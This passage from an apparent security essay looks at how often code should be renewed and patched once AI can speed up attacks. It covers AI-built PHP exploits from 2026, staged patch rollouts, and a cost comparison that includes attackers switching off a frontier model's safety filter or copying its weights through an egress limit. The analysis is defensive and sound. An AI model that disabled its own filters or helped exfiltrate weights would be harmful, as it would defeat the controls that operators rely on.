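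The company couldn't have agents rewrite the app every 72 minutes, so it would need a tool that generates variants automatically, as ASPIRE does. If the code changes every few seconds, as it does in some pay-television systems, an agent may still not have time to read it and run tests. But the agent might write a script that analyses each later version in a fraction of a second. Abrath and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that attackers would find such work hard to automate, but that assumption now looks much less safe.

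### How old PHP bugs became an emergency

AI can also make neglected bugs more dangerous. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024. The bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team called Calif used AI to help build working exploits that could take over a server without a password.

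*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches. Details leaked on 20 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes the next day, and mass attempts began soon afterwards. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, and then published an exploit.

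Restoring a clean image would have reinstalled the flaws. An operator who installed new versions weekly, on a schedule unrelated to the patch's release, had an 89% chance of still being vulnerable 19 hours after the patch came out. For an operator who installed them daily, the chance was 21%. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but here it would have left servers exposed just as the attacks increased. An operator who normally waits needs a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes and to check quickly that they are genuine.

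Practice with renewal can help in such an emergency. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. Deniz's team, which already had a list of which servers ran which version and automatic tools for upgrading them, secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours. Anyone who replaces code every week needs much the same list and tools, so scheduled renewal can speed up an urgent patch even if the schedule would not have stopped the attack.

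Whittaker writes that the expected wave of mass hacking was largely averted. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. It is hard to tell from the outcome, because the rapid patching may have prevented much of the damage.

### The cost of hurrying

The defence against the PHP flaws also caused disruption, since the official advice was to take websites offline until the patch arrived. A hurried patch can cause an outage too. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to urgent patching. It was one of several outages at large organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026, with others at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that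 a cyberattack had caused them. The outages as a group provide little evidence about the risk of patching.

Operators can limit this risk by updating in stages. For example, an operator with 100 servers could install an urgent patch on five of them and watch for an hour before updating the rest. A patch that crashes servers would then take down 5% of the service instead of all of it, but the other 95 servers would stay vulnerable for an extra hour. If attacks are already under way, the operator may do better to switch off the vulnerable feature during the test.

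Some faults take longer to appear. The LiteLLM defect that filled servers' memory grew worse with every retry, so an hour on five lightly used servers might not have revealed it. The operator therefore also needs a quick way to restore the old version, but restoring it is safe only if someone has blocked the original attack by other means.

### Three services compared

The table compares the costs for a video app like those ASPIRE protects, an ordinary web server, and a service that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

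| | Protected video app | Ordinary web server | Frontier-model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one success | A film, or income from selling an altered app | The server's data and the use of the machine | Possibly the whole model, or answers that a filter would block |
| Cost of a new variant | Low with an automatic tool | Low for a new build, 15–21 cents a line for an AI rewrite | Similar for the code, but the weights need a separate method |
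| Cost of re-analysis | Falling, but attackers may have little time | Almost nothing if the same exploit works | Almost nothing if the same exploit works, more for unfamiliar private code |
| Cost of interruption | A short delay for one viewer | Seconds, or almost none with a spare server | Minutes of lost work on expensive accelerators |
| Does the attacker's gain expire? | Yes for access to live video, no for a copied film | Yes for control, no for copied data | Yes for control of a filter, no for copied weights |

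The video app's entries favour the defender most. An automatic tool can produce variants with little effort, each interruption affects one viewer, and a live broadcast soon loses its value. The entry for re-analysis is uncertain because ASPIRE's testers never attacked a version with renewal. The results from games and SRE-Bench suggest that re-analysis is getting easier, but they don't measure how long an agent needs when the code keeps changing.

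For the web server, the two entries that require the least work from the defender are a new build and a short interruption. They let the operator remove intruders often, but the attacker needs just as little work to return if the exploit still works. An AI rewrite might break the exploit, and how much this helps depends on $s$, the share of flaws that survive. The Bun project doesn't give an estimate of $s$, because Sumner counted bugs and regressions, not exploits that worked on both versions.

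The frontier-model service loses more from each interruption, but daily rotation with ten-minute restarts would use only about 0.7% of its capacity. Anyone who had switched off a filter would then have to do it again every day. No one has yet measured the benefit for ADA, the closest proposal.

For theft of the weights, cheaper analysis matters less than the value of the model. Suppose a thief values the model at $100 million and needs six weeks to copy it through the 10 KB-a-second egress limit described earlier. The operator installs a different version of the code every day, and the thief has to analyse each one before getting back in. Analysing all 42 versions would cost the thief $126,000 at $3,000 each, or $2,100 at $50 each. Neither amount would deter this thief, so the daily changes would help mainly by giving the operator 42 chances to notice a break-in before the copy was complete.
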